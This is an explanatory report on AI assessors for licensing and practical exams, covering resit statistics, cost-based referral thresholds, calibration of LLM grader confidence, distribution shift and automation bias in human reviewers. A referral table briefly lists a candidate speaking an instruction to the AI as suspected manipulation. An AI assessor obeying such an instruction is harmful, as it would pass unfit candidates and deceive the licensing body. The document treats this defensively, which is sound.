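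In practice, this candidate's standard error might never fall to 0.15. If every question is scored right or wrong and perfectly matched to the candidate's ability, the standard error is about 2/√n after n questions. It falls to 0.20 after 100 questions but takes 178 to reach 0.15, which is more than the exam allows. (The NCLEX gives partial credit on some questions, which can make them more informative, but it also includes unscored trial questions.) At 150 questions, the error would be about 0.16 and the threshold about 0.27. The candidate would then pass under the maximum-length rule, with about 94% certainty.

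Someone who finishes only 0.01 above the standard also passes, although the chance that their true ability is above it is about 52%. Close cases are fairly common. In 2025, 20.5% of first-time US-educated candidates, nearly 40,000 people, answered the maximum number of questions. Another 59.1% needed only the minimum number, and many of them were probably far enough from the standard for the certainty to be well above 95%.

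The time limit now matters much less, since only 0.5% of these candidates used all five hours. When the exam was longer, about 3% ran out of time, and NCSBN applied a stricter rule to them, passing them only if each of their last 60 ability estimates was above the standard. In the first year, 56% of them finished with an estimate above the standard, but only 36% passed.

Julian and Bontempo tested this rule on 228 candidates who had completed all 250 scored questions the exam then allowed. They cut each record short and compared the early decision with the final result. After 150 questions, the simple estimate would have passed 43 people who went on to fail and failed 29 who went on to pass. The stricter rule would have wrongly passed 14 and wrongly failed 73. Julian and Bontempo call false passes the more serious error in licensing, but today's exam uses the simple estimate.

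An AI assessor for practical exams could collect more evidence near the pass mark, as the NCLEX does. A dispatcher whose result is clear after three simulated calls could stop there, and a borderline one could take three more. Doubling the number of calls cuts the random error by about 29%, but it doesn't reduce errors that the AI makes on every call, and a calculation like the NCLEX's would not account for those errors in its 95% confidence. The AI assessor need not copy the NCLEX's forced decision at the end, since it can refer the case to an examiner.

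### What resits do to the numbers

If 800 of 1,000 candidates are competent, and the AI passes 95% of those 800 and 10% of the other 200, it will correctly pass 760 people, wrongly fail 40 and wrongly pass 20. This means 1 in 39 of the people it passes is not competent.

Suppose everyone who fails can try again, up to three attempts in total. If candidates learn nothing between attempts and each attempt is independent, an unfit candidate fails all three with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. The other 27.1% of unfit candidates pass, or about 54 of the 200.

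| Attempts allowed | Competent candidates passed | Unfit candidates passed | Unfit share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 20 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 798 | 38 | 4.5% |
| 3 | 800 | 54 | 6.3% |

The second attempt is a reasonable trade, since it passes 38 more competent people and 18 more unfit ones. The third passes 2 more competent people and 16 more unfit ones. By then nearly all the competent candidates have passed, so almost everyone still trying is unfit. NCSBN allows up to eight attempts a year, with at least 45 days between them. With eight attempts, 114 of the 200 unfit candidates would pass this imaginary exam.

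Real candidates study between attempts, and some become competent, so these figures are too pessimistic for an exam with good training before resits. But an assessor can't assume that candidates improve much. *Publications & Reports*, from the Canadian assessment body Touchstone Institute, says that resits do not significantly improve borderline candidates' results. In 2025, US-educated candidates repeating the NCLEX passed 52.7% of the time. Those who passed included people who had learned more, people whom the exam had wrongly failed before, and people who got lucky.

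The assumption of independence is less safe for an AI than for a series of human examiners. Suppose the 10% false-pass rate comes entirely from the AI's fixed inability to recognise a leading question, and 20 of the unfit candidates have no other weakness. Those 20 pass at the first attempt and the other 180 fail every time, so resits add no false passes unless the others find out about the flaw, in which case the total could rise far above 54. Resits would also stop correcting false fails. If the AI fails 40 competent candidates because it mishears their accents, they will probably fail a third attempt too. For the same reason, asking one AI to mark a performance twice is a poor substitute for a second opinion.

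The remedies for lucky resits each have a cost:

- **Average the scores.** With a standard error of 4 points, a candidate whose true score is 72 has about a 54% chance of reaching 75 at least once in three attempts. If the average of all attempts so far has to reach 75, the chance is about 29%. But someone who scores 60, studies hard and then scores 85 would average 72.5 and fail. Using the best or the latest score avoids this unfairness, but does nothing about luck, because candidates stop once they pass.
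- **Raise the pass mark for resits.** This targets the problem directly, but Margolis and colleagues warn that holding candidates to different standards may raise equal protection concerns, meaning the US constitutional rule against states treating similar people differently without good reason. NCSBN applies one standard to every exam.
- **Limit attempts or require training.** Washington State now allows four NCLEX attempts, after which a candidate must complete an approved preparation course, as WHCA, a health care association there, reports. Everyone still faces the same standard, which should make the rule easier to defend. A course that only teaches people to pass the exam would protect nobody, though.
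- **Use new questions.** The NCLEX never repeats a question that a candidate has already seen. This may matter less than it seems, as *Repeat Testing Effects on Credentialing Exams* describes a small body of research in which repeating the identical test gave no unfair advantage. In a practical exam the risk is probably greater, because a candidate who knows that the animal is a snake knows which advice to give.

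Requiring training after two failures, combined with using new scenarios, seems the best starting point. It would also make sense for expert examiners to mark third attempts themselves, against the same standard. Third attempts are relatively few and include the highest share of unfit candidates, and an examiner may notice that the AI has been failing someone for a bad reason.

### Why not just raise the pass mark?

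If false passes can kill people, an assessor could demand a higher score from everyone, but this would also fail more competent candidates. In the example above, if the scores of the competent and the unfit candidates follow bell curves of the same width, raising the mark enough to halve the false-pass rate, from 10% to 5%, would lower the pass rate of competent candidates from 95% to 90%. At the first attempt, the exam would keep out 10 more unfit people and 40 more competent ones.

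Resits correct most wrong failures if the errors are random. With the higher mark, about 799 of the 800 competent candidates would still pass within three attempts, and about 29 of the unfit would pass, instead of 54 with the lower mark. That is a fairly strong argument for the higher mark. However, competent candidates who fail lose time and money (the NCLEX costs $200 a try), and some will give up. If the failures come from a fixed flaw in the assessment, all 80 competent candidates who fail the first time may never pass.

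Failing competent people can also be dangerous. Margolis and colleagues point out that false fails may limit the supply of qualified practitioners. An understaffed dispatch centre answers calls more slowly, and nurses on an understaffed ward make more mistakes. The licensing body should decide how many false fails to accept to prevent one false pass, and the answer may differ between a city with plenty of applicants and a rural county with two dispatchers.

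Raising the pass mark can also affect some groups more than others. Under the 80% rule in US guidelines on employment tests, a test has a disparate impact if a protected group, such as one defined by race or sex, passes at less than 80% of the majority's rate. If 90% of the majority and 75% of a minority pass, the ratio is 83%. If the mark then rises by 0.3 of a standard deviation and scores are bell-shaped, the pass rates fall to about 84% and 65%. The ratio drops to 77%, below the 80% threshold, although the exam's content and marking are unchanged.

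If an exam fails the 80% rule, the body that runs it may have to show that the exam and its pass mark reflect the job, though the failure alone does not prove bias. Black and Hispanic teachers in New York began *Gulino v. Board of Education* in 1996, and the litigation has lasted more than two decades. The court treated a teacher certification exam as an employment test and found, among other faults, that its makers had set the pass mark from a small subset of questions without defining minimum competence. Although teaching is a different occupation, a nursing or dispatch board that raised its pass mark by five points just to be safe would have trouble answering the same criticism.

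Raising the pass mark does not help when the AI wrongly credits a critical step, because a candidate can miss that step and still score far above any plausible mark. Clearer requirements and better evidence on critical steps would help. More tasks for borderline candidates would reduce both random wrong passes and random wrong failures, which a higher mark cannot do.

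## When the AI should withhold a decision and refer the candidate to a human

An AI assessor can pass or fail a candidate, or it can gather more evidence, for instance by setting another task or checking a second camera. It can also escalate the case by sending it, with the evidence, to a human examiner to decide. The AI abstains whenever it gives neither a pass nor a fail. Its coverage is the share of cases it decides without escalating.

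An abstention must not count as a fail. The candidate may have done everything right but had a faulty microphone, and with a recorded fail they would lose an attempt, a fee and perhaps a job. Software can unintentionally fail a candidate by giving zero points for a critical step the AI couldn't see. Exam software should store abstentions as a separate result that uses up no attempts. The AI should pick that result from a fixed list, because inferring it from free text is less reliable. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of general question answering, a fixed text-matching rule agreed with carefully checked labels on only 83.8% of one sample of replies.

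### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the candidate is competent. Suppose the licensing body decides that a false pass costs 20 times as much as a false fail, and that a review costs 0.3 of a false fail, counting the examiner's time and the candidate's wait. If the reviewer is always right, the expected costs are:

- Pass: 20 × (1 − p)
- Fail: 1 × p
- Escalate: 0.3

The expected loss from passing a candidate is no greater than that from a review when 20 × (1 − p) ≤ 0.3, which means p ≥ 0.985. The expected loss from failing a candidate is no greater than that from a review when p ≤ 0.3. Between those values, the AI should refer the candidate to a human examiner. A certifying body with no examiners would compare only passing and failing, and would pass anyone with p ≥ 20/21, or about 0.952. It would therefore pass a candidate with p = 0.97, whom the AI should refer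 when an examiner is available.

C. K. Chow worked out this kind of rule in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the simplest version, in which either kind of error carries a penalty of 1 and referring the case to a human carries a penalty of c. The system certifies a candidate if the probability that they are competent is above 1 − c, refuses if it is below c, and refers the cases in between. With c = 0.2, it needs more than 80% certainty to decide either way. If the two errors carry different penalties, the thresholds are no longer symmetric, as in the example.

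The costs are a policy choice, like the pass mark. If a false pass costs 100, the AI needs a p of at least 0.997 to pass a candidate without human review. If a review costs more than about 0.95, as it could where the nearest examiner is a day's drive away, referring a candidate is never worthwhile.

The lower threshold lets a machine fail someone who has a 30% chance of being competent, and many people will object to that. A body could escalate every fail instead. In the earlier example of 100 dispatchers, the AI failed 21, of whom 4 were fit. Reviewing all 21 would have a weight of 6.3, while the false fails it prevented would have a weight of 4, so on these numbers it isn't worth doing. A body that does it anyway is giving a false fail a weight of more than 1, which seems reasonable when the alternative is telling a person that no human looked at their exam.

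### When p or the reviewer is wrong

The rule gives the lowest expected cost only if p is exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. Suppose the AI states 0.985 but the true figure is 0.95, so that 50 out of 1,000 such candidates are unfit instead of 15. Each pass now has an expected cost of 1.0, more than three times the cost of a review. Even failing all 1,000 would have a slightly lower expected cost, at 0.95 each. A small error in p near the top of the scale therefore raises the expected cost a lot. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the probabilities were significantly wrong.

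Reviewers make mistakes too. In a study at a Paris medical school, *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* (Sidali, Soret and colleagues, 2026), three doctors marked 902 written answers twice, at least three months apart. Their agreement with their own earlier marks was 0.85, 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Suppose the reviewer passes 10% of unfit candidates and fails 5% of fit ones. Escalating then costs

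0.3 + 20 × 0.10 × (1 − p) + 0.05 × p

The upper threshold falls only slightly, from 0.985 to 0.981, but the lower one rises from 0.3 to 0.78. The AI would now fail people who have a three in four chance of being competent, because sending them to a lax reviewer risks too many false passes. This would be a terrible way to treat candidates, even though the arithmetic is right. The sensible response is to improve the review, perhaps by using two examiners. If that cuts the reviewers' false-pass rate to 2%, the lower threshold falls to 0.52. Escalation also remains the best choice for a candidate whose probability of being competent is stated as 0.985 but is really 0.95, with an expected loss of about 0.45, compared with 1.0 for a pass.

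### Where the probability comes from

An AI's stated confidence in its verdict has to be converted into p, the probability that the candidate should pass. If the AI fails a candidate with 90% confidence, p is 0.10. The confidence also has to apply to the whole result. An AI that is 98.5% sure of its judgment on each of ten critical steps is only 86% sure that all ten judgments are right, if its errors are independent. At best, p is the probability that a panel of examiners would pass this performance, and it doesn't account for the luck of which tasks the candidate got.

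The easiest way to find out how confident a model is in a mark is to ask it for a number. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, tested this on seven openly available models marking science and chemistry answers. They measured calibration as the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy. The gap was 0.166 for self-reported confidence, 0.229 for agreement among five repeated runs, and 0.235 for the probability the model assigned to the word "yes" or "no". Asking worked best, but a gap of 0.166 is far too large when the difference between 0.985 and 0.95 matters. When they allowed an error rate of 10% among accepted marks, the larger models could mark 31% of one set of short science answers without a human, but under 4% of the long chemistry answers. Today's strongest models are probably better, but a licensing body should still expect to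 refer most candidates to a human at first.

A confidence score can also be well calibrated on average but useless for deciding whom to refer. If 80% of candidates are competent and the AI states 0.8 for every one of them, it is perfectly calibrated and would refer everyone to a human. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found something close to this when they tested a small model on general question answering. The average gap between the model's self-reported confidence and its actual accuracy was only 0.07, but the scores took just 8 different values across 10,705 answers and hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state had a larger gap, 0.22, but separated them far better. The classifier's scores are the better starting point, because a later adjustment can correct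 the numbers but can't improve how they rank the cases.

#### Repeated runs and several models

Disagreement between repeated runs is a good reason to refer a candidate to a human, but agreement is only a weak reason to pass one, because an AI can repeat the same wrong verdict. In the tests by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, 89.5% of five-run votes were unanimous, while accuracy averaged no more than about 78% on any of the three sets of answers. At least 11% of all answers must therefore have received the same wrong mark five times. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had three models mark 996 school science answers three times each. DeepSeek was the most consistent, but about a third of the answers it counted as correct were officially wrong, a slightly higher share than for the other two.

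Using several models should help more if they make different mistakes, but often they don't. Zhao and Li found correlations of about 0.9 between the three models' scores. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that a committee of five models had an average error of 0.216 on 771 university physics questions, compared with 0.202 for the best single model.

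Two models may disagree because they follow different marking procedures. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes chat-based exams in which a second model, marking 40 finished transcripts, matched the original grade only 35% of the time. Re-marking the transcripts with the original model showed that the difference came from the procedure, because the live system had built up its grade turn by turn. A certifying body that uses disagreement as a warning should first make sure both models follow the same procedure.

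#### Simulated annotators

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses one model to imitate a panel. For an exam, the AI would see a few recordings marked by examiner A and estimate the probability that the new candidate passes. It would do the same with recordings marked by examiners B, C, D and E, and average the five results. If these are 0.99, 0.97, 0.98, 0.70 and 0.96, the average is 0.92 and the case goes to a person.

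Jung and colleagues tested this method by asking GPT-4 which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and it cut the model's calibration gap from 0.217 to 0.095. When they gave the examples random labels, the gap still fell to 0.113, so most of the gain on that test seems to have come from varying the prompt and only a little from imitating real people. The method is useful, but nobody should describe it to candidates as the opinion of five examiners.

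#### Calibrating on cases that examiners have marked

All of these scores need checking against reference decisions. The simplest correction, temperature scaling, turns the stated probability into log-odds, divides by a number T and turns the result back:

corrected p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L/T)), where L = ln(p / (1 − p))

A temperature (T) of 1.42 lowers a confidence of 0.985 to 0.95. The certifying body picks the T that best fits recordings that examiners have already marked. It can't reuse a T from another exam, because the best value can differ widely. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) found best values of 0.34, 1.17 and 1.82 for three sets of student answers, so the model's confidence was too low on the first set and too high on the other two.

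Their system sends low-confidence answers to teachers. They report that it marks 35–65% of answers alone at expert level, which they define as a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of at least 0.80. Their detailed results are weaker. On the school science answers, kappa for the accepted marks never reached 0.80 and was only 0.41 in one round. On the engineering answers, raising the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 increased kappa from 0.67 to 0.84 but reduced the share of answers the system marked alone from 90% to 45%.

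*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) estimates confidence in a mark from the model's own signals and from past human marking. It groups similar answers and checks whether people gave those in each group the same mark. If they didn't, a new answer in that group is risky to mark automatically, however confident the model is. A classifier trained on 10% of the human-marked answers then produces the final probability. Without referrals, 70.4% of the model's marks were right. When the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence went to people, about 90% of the model's marks on the rest were right.

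The same idea could work for dispatchers who rephrase a protocol question, if the body keeps records of where its examiners disagreed. But even after those referrals, one mark in ten was wrong, and the cost rule above allows only 15 unfit candidates among 1,000 borderline passes, or 1.5%. To show with 95% confidence that a group of AI passes contains no more than 1.5% errors, the body needs examiners to check about 200 of them and find no errors.

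Williamson warns that the confidence measures of current AI don't necessarily reflect its accuracy. Ofqual (2026) considers AI "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. A cautious certifying body could start by sending every case to examiners and recording p without acting on it, which would also produce the data it needs for calibration.

### How "Trust or Escalate" sets a threshold

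Jung and colleagues do not assume that the confidence score is well calibrated. They use human-marked cases to find a threshold above which the model can be trusted, with a margin for luck. Someone first chooses a tolerated disagreement rate, α, and a tolerated chance, δ, that the procedure itself fails. The procedure then works like this:

1. Collect cases that people have already judged. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500.
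2. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and look only at cases where the model's confidence is at least that high.
3. Count the disagreements with the human verdict, and compute the highest true disagreement rate that is still plausible given that count.
4. If that rate is no higher than α, lower the threshold a little and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

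Suppose α is 5% and δ is 10%. At a threshold of 0.99, the model decides 100 cases and gets 1 wrong, and the upper limit on its error rate is 3.8%. At 0.95, it decides 200 and gets 5 wrong, with an upper limit of 4.6%. At 0.90, it decides 260 and gets 10 wrong. The observed error rate is then 3.8%, but the upper limit is 5.9%, which is above α, so the threshold stays at 0.95.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model agrees with people on at least 1 − α of the cases it decides. It holds even if the confidence score is poor, though a poor score will leave few cases above the threshold. It also holds for a chain of models, where a less expensive model decides the cases it can and passes the rest to a stronger one, as long as δ is divided among the models.

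Jung and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, using Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a chain. With a target of 90% agreement with people on which of two summaries was better, the chain decided 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of runs, about as often as promised. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its stated confidence was 90% covered 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42% of runs. Choosing the threshold that just met the target on the marked cases, with no margin, met it in 47.5% of runs. On chatbot answers, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time. With a target of 85%, the chain decided 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91% of runs.

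The method also tended to abstain on the right cases. People agreed with each other less on the chatbot comparisons it left undecided (81.5%) than on those it decided (90.2%). These models are now old, but the procedure doesn't depend on which model is used.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a second method of evaluating uncertain cases before abstaining. This increased the share of cases decided, and the observed error stayed within the target in every configuration tested. An assessor could similarly give a borderline candidate another task, as long as the error guarantee covers both stages together.

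### Limiting false passes instead of disagreement

A guarantee of 95% agreement with the panel doesn't set a separate limit on false passes. If the AI decides 700 cases alone and disagrees with the panel on 35, all 35 may be unfit people it passed.

Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, come closer to what licensing requires. Their AI judges whether other AI programs have completed a task. It has one threshold for releasing work as successful and another for rejecting it, each with its own error limit, and people judge the rest. They concentrate on rejections because that is where they could certify a useful amount of work. Most attempts in their data were failures, whereas most licence candidates are competent, so passes may be easier to certify in an exam, though nobody should assume this.

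Their limit on the release side applies to the share of passes that are wrong, not the false-pass rate, which is the share of unfit candidates who pass. If the AI passes 500 candidates alone and 10 of them are unfit, only 2% of its passes are wrong. But if there were only 20 unfit candidates in total, it has passed half of them. To limit the false-pass rate, the body should run the procedure only on candidates whom the panel failed, and count how many the AI would pass at each threshold. If the AI would pass none of 59 such candidates, the body can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, the body needs 299 candidates with no false passes. The AI should then use the stricter of this pass threshold and the one from the cost rule.

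The overall false-pass rate includes the reviewers' mistakes as well as the AI's. Suppose the AI passes 2% of unfit candidates on its own and refers another 60% to reviewers, who pass a tenth of those. The overall rate is then 2% + 6% = 8%, and 6 of those 8 points come from the reviewers.

### When the candidates change

The guarantee depends on new cases being similar to the marked ones and independent of each other. Exams can fail both conditions. If 500 recordings come evenly from ten scenarios, and the AI misunderstands one scenario, it misjudges all fifty recordings of it. Gan and colleagues found that on one set of tasks, the standard method approved a threshold covering 98% of cases, but the error exceeded its limit in 17.5% of checks instead of the promised 5%. They propose redrawing whole tasks at random many times, and accepting a threshold only if the error stays within the limit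 in nearly all the draws. In an exam, this means redrawing scenarios, and probably test centres too. The method needs a fair number of them. Gan and colleagues concluded that one of their sets, with only 13 tasks, was too small to certify anything.

A change in who takes the exam can do as much harm. Suppose a p of 0.985 is correct for a group in which 80% of candidates are competent. Among resit candidates, of whom only half are competent, the same performance would justify a p of about 0.94, because unfit people now give a larger share of the strong-looking performances. The AI would still report 0.985, which is another reason for examiners to mark third attempts themselves.

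Jung and colleagues tested a mild change by setting the threshold on answers from some chatbots and applying it to answers from others. The target still held in over 90% of runs, though with the target set at 85%, coverage fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested fairly small models on harsher changes, including new subjects and questions with no correct option. With their best scores, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, compared with 5 to 15 for a simpler score based on the model's highest probability. They state that no guarantee is possible for changes the system has never seen.

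A simple alarm can compare the mix of verdicts in the last 50 cases with the usual mix. In tests, it caught 95–99% of the changes in that mix that other detectors missed. If an AI normally passes 79% of dispatchers but passes 48 of the last 50, the certifying body should find out why. A training school may have improved, or the scenario may have leaked. Until the body knows, it should use a stricter threshold or refer every candidate to a human. It should do the same after changing the microphones, the tasks or the AI model, until it has new reference decisions.

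### Cases to refer whatever the confidence

An AI assessor's confidence reflects only the evidence it received, so its confidence may be high because a sentence that would have changed the verdict is missing. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) recommends flagging uncertain, inconsistent and operationally incomplete cases for human review. A licensing exam needs a longer list of reasons for referral, and ordinary software or the staff in the room should apply as much of that list as possible.

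| Trigger | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or poor recording | The candidate's back hides the syringe | Check other cameras and logs, then escalate |
| Unlisted method that may be valid | A mechanic follows a different approved procedure | Escalate to an examiner who knows the equipment |
| Disputed critical step | Two models disagree on whether the dispatcher confirmed the address | Escalate with that part of the recording |
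| Disability accommodation or unfamiliar accent | A candidate with a stammer needs longer to give instructions | Escalate unless tests show that the AI marks such candidates accurately |
| Doubtful identity | The face on camera does not match the photo | Hold the result until a person has checked |
| Suspected manipulation | The candidate's speech includes an instruction to the AI | Hold the result and keep the recording |
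| Danger during the test | A mechanic reaches towards a part that could move | Someone in the room stops the test immediately |

Missing evidence can have a large effect on an AI's marks. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) compares a model's marks with people's on 67 recorded dialogues from clinical exam stations for medical training. Agreement was 0.41 overall but 0.85 at stations where the candidate only talked to the patient and had no documents to analyse. The result is preliminary, but the likely reason for the difference is that a dialogue contains little of what the candidate did with an X-ray or a lab report.

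Unlisted methods are a problem for any marking scheme. Williamson notes that answers are hardest to mark automatically when candidates can be right in many ways that nobody predicted. As with dispatchers' wording, the AI should refer anything on neither the acceptable nor the failing list to an examiner.

Poor transcription is a fairer reason to refer a candidate than a foreign accent. For example, the AI could refer any candidate when two speech recognition programs produce different text for a critical instruction. Referring everyone with a foreign accent would delay their licences and treat them differently because of where they come from. Candidates should also be able to ask for a human examiner without giving a reason. If a candidate has disability accommodations, the examiner needs to know what they are, but not the diagnosis.

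Danger during a test is the only reason for referral that can't wait for a review queue. An AI watching the video may raise an alarm, but a qualified person with the power to stop the work has to be present. Stopping the test shouldn't automatically fail the candidate, since a faulty tool may have caused the danger.

If each of the seven triggers independently affected 3% of candidates, about 19% would need human review, not counting those referred because the AI had low confidence. A certification body that budgets for reviewing 5% will soon be under pressure to switch some triggers off.

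### A mechanic, a dispatcher and a nurse

A candidate mechanic has to secure three small screws with safety wire. The AI's list of accepted methods contains only the double-twist method, in which two strands run twisted together between the screws, but the candidate runs a single strand through all three. The photographs are sharp, and the AI is 99% confident that the work is wrong, so p is 0.01 and the cost rule would fail the candidate. But some procedures allow a single wire for small, closely spaced screws, so the trigger for unlisted methods overrides the cost rule. The AI sends the case to an examiner with the photographs, the task sheet and the relevant page of the manual. If the examiner finds the method valid for this assembly, the certifying body should add it to the list and look for earlier candidates who failed for using it.

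After three simulated calls, a candidate for a dispatcher job has a calibrated p of 0.96. No trigger applies. The candidate clearly got every critical step right but gave callers some muddled instructions. The expected loss is 0.8 for passing the candidate and 0.96 for failing them, so a review, at 0.3, is better than either.

The AI could instead make a fourth call. Suppose the call costs 0.05, and past data suggest a 60% chance that p will rise to 0.99 and a 40% chance that it will fall to 0.915. If p rises, the candidate passes, at an expected cost of 0.2. If it falls, the case goes to an examiner, at a cost of 0.3. The total expected cost is 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.29, barely less than the 0.3 for escalating immediately. If an examiner is free, the AI may as well escalate now. If the examiners have a two-week backlog, the extra call makes more sense.

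A nursing candidate gives a mannequin an injection, and the AI reports p = 0.995. But the candidate's shoulder blocked the camera for four seconds when they should have been checking the patient's wristband, and the barcode scanner has no record of a wristband scan. Checking the patient's identity is a critical step, so the AI first looks for a second camera angle and for audio of the candidate asking the patient's name. If it finds neither, it records "can't tell" for that step and refers the candidate to a human.

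The format in *LLM-Based Data Generation and Clinical Skills Evaluation for Low-Resource French OSCEs* (2026) would suit the referral. For each criterion, its model gives a short justification, the most relevant parts of the transcript and a true-or-false decision. Here the decision would be "can't tell", and the evidence would include the four seconds of blocked video and the empty scanner log. An examiner who was in the room and saw the check can settle the question. If nobody saw it, the candidate should repeat the injection free of charge, without losing an attempt.

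## Human review and appeals

An examiner who reviews an escalated case may judge it independently or simply approve the AI's finding. The record looks the same either way, with a qualified person's name beside the result. What the examiner sees before deciding largely determines which happens.

### What a wrong verdict does to an expert

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

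Most of the experiments come from medicine. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. The 76.1% includes the three cases without planted errors, so the drop on the three with errors was probably about twice as large. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically, and about 70% chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

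Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

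The closest experiment to exam marking used 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed each teacher a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and said that either a colleague or an AI had given it. The mark was always wrong, since each exercise deserved either 8 or 2, and a checklist showed which answers were correct. When the work deserved 8, teachers' own marks were about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and about 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the distance from the fair mark was 22% larger with the AI label.

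Lenient marks cause false passes. Teachers corrected these marks poorly, and labelling them as AI-generated made no clear difference. When work that deserved a 2 came with a suggested mark of 5, the teachers' own marks were still 1.8 to 1.9 points away from 2 on average. No group marked without a suggestion, so it isn't clear how much of this error came from the suggested 5 and how much from ordinary generosity.

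The harm can also be small. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI help for pathologists, who did worse by adopting a wrong suggestion in only 12 of 5,264 readings. But the AI was wrong in 120 of those readings, so about one in ten of its wrong suggestions did harm. A more accurate AI would make fewer wrong suggestions, but it wouldn't make the examiner better at catching them.

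### Three ways to review

| Design | What the examiner sees before deciding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blind re-marking | The recording and the requirements | Slow, and the examiner may miss a moment the AI found |
| Evidence without the verdict | Also the passages the AI picked out, for and against | The choice of passages can steer the examiner |
| Verdict shown | Also the AI's result | Automation bias |

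Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared showing people an AI's recommendation with showing them only the evidence. They asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was about the same in every group, but people who saw a recommendation said yes on weaker evidence than people with no AI, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as people with no AI, but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the size of the effect may not carry over to examiners. Its direction is still worrying, because an examiner who needs less evidence to credit a step will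 pass more unfit candidates.

A wrong verdict from the AI assessor can mislead human reviewers even when it comes with an explanation. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Experts can also trust an AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and did no better with them on average. It concludes that it is usually better to give a case to either a person or the AI alone than to a person with AI help.

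A third option is to have a person and an AI decide independently, with a second person breaking the tie if they differ. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *Beyond AI advice*, using existing human and AI judgements from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. The rule was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, and needed a tie-break in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

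The gain came from cases where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the rule did about 12 points worse than giving advice. People who had already reached the correct answer ignored wrong advice 80% of the time, but the tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, probably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. A licensing body cares more about false passes than about average accuracy, so it should change the rule for critical steps. If the AI or the first examiner finds that a candidate missed a critical step, the candidate should pass only if two examiners independently credit that step. This will delay some competent candidates and fail a few.

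For escalated cases, the following order keeps most of the benefits of both blind re-marking and the AI's evidence:

1. The examiner marks the recording without seeing the AI's verdict or its estimate of p, and saves the result.
2. The software then shows the passages the AI picked out.
3. The examiner may change the mark, but must say which passage justified the change.
4. If the final mark differs from the AI's on a critical step or on the overall result, the case goes to another examiner.

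The saved marks can also be used to measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes counting how often wrong AI output leads a person to change an initially correct judgement.

### What the examiner receives

For the nurse whose shoulder hid the wristband, the file would contain:

- **The whole recording**, from every camera, with the scanner log.
- **The requirement**, in the exact words of the standard: "Checks the patient's identity before giving the drug."
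- **The reason for escalation**, in neutral words: "View blocked for four seconds. Identity check needs a decision."
- **The evidence for and against**, with times, released after the first mark. The candidate glanced towards the wrist before the view was blocked, but the scanner recorded nothing and the microphone picked up no question about the patient's name.

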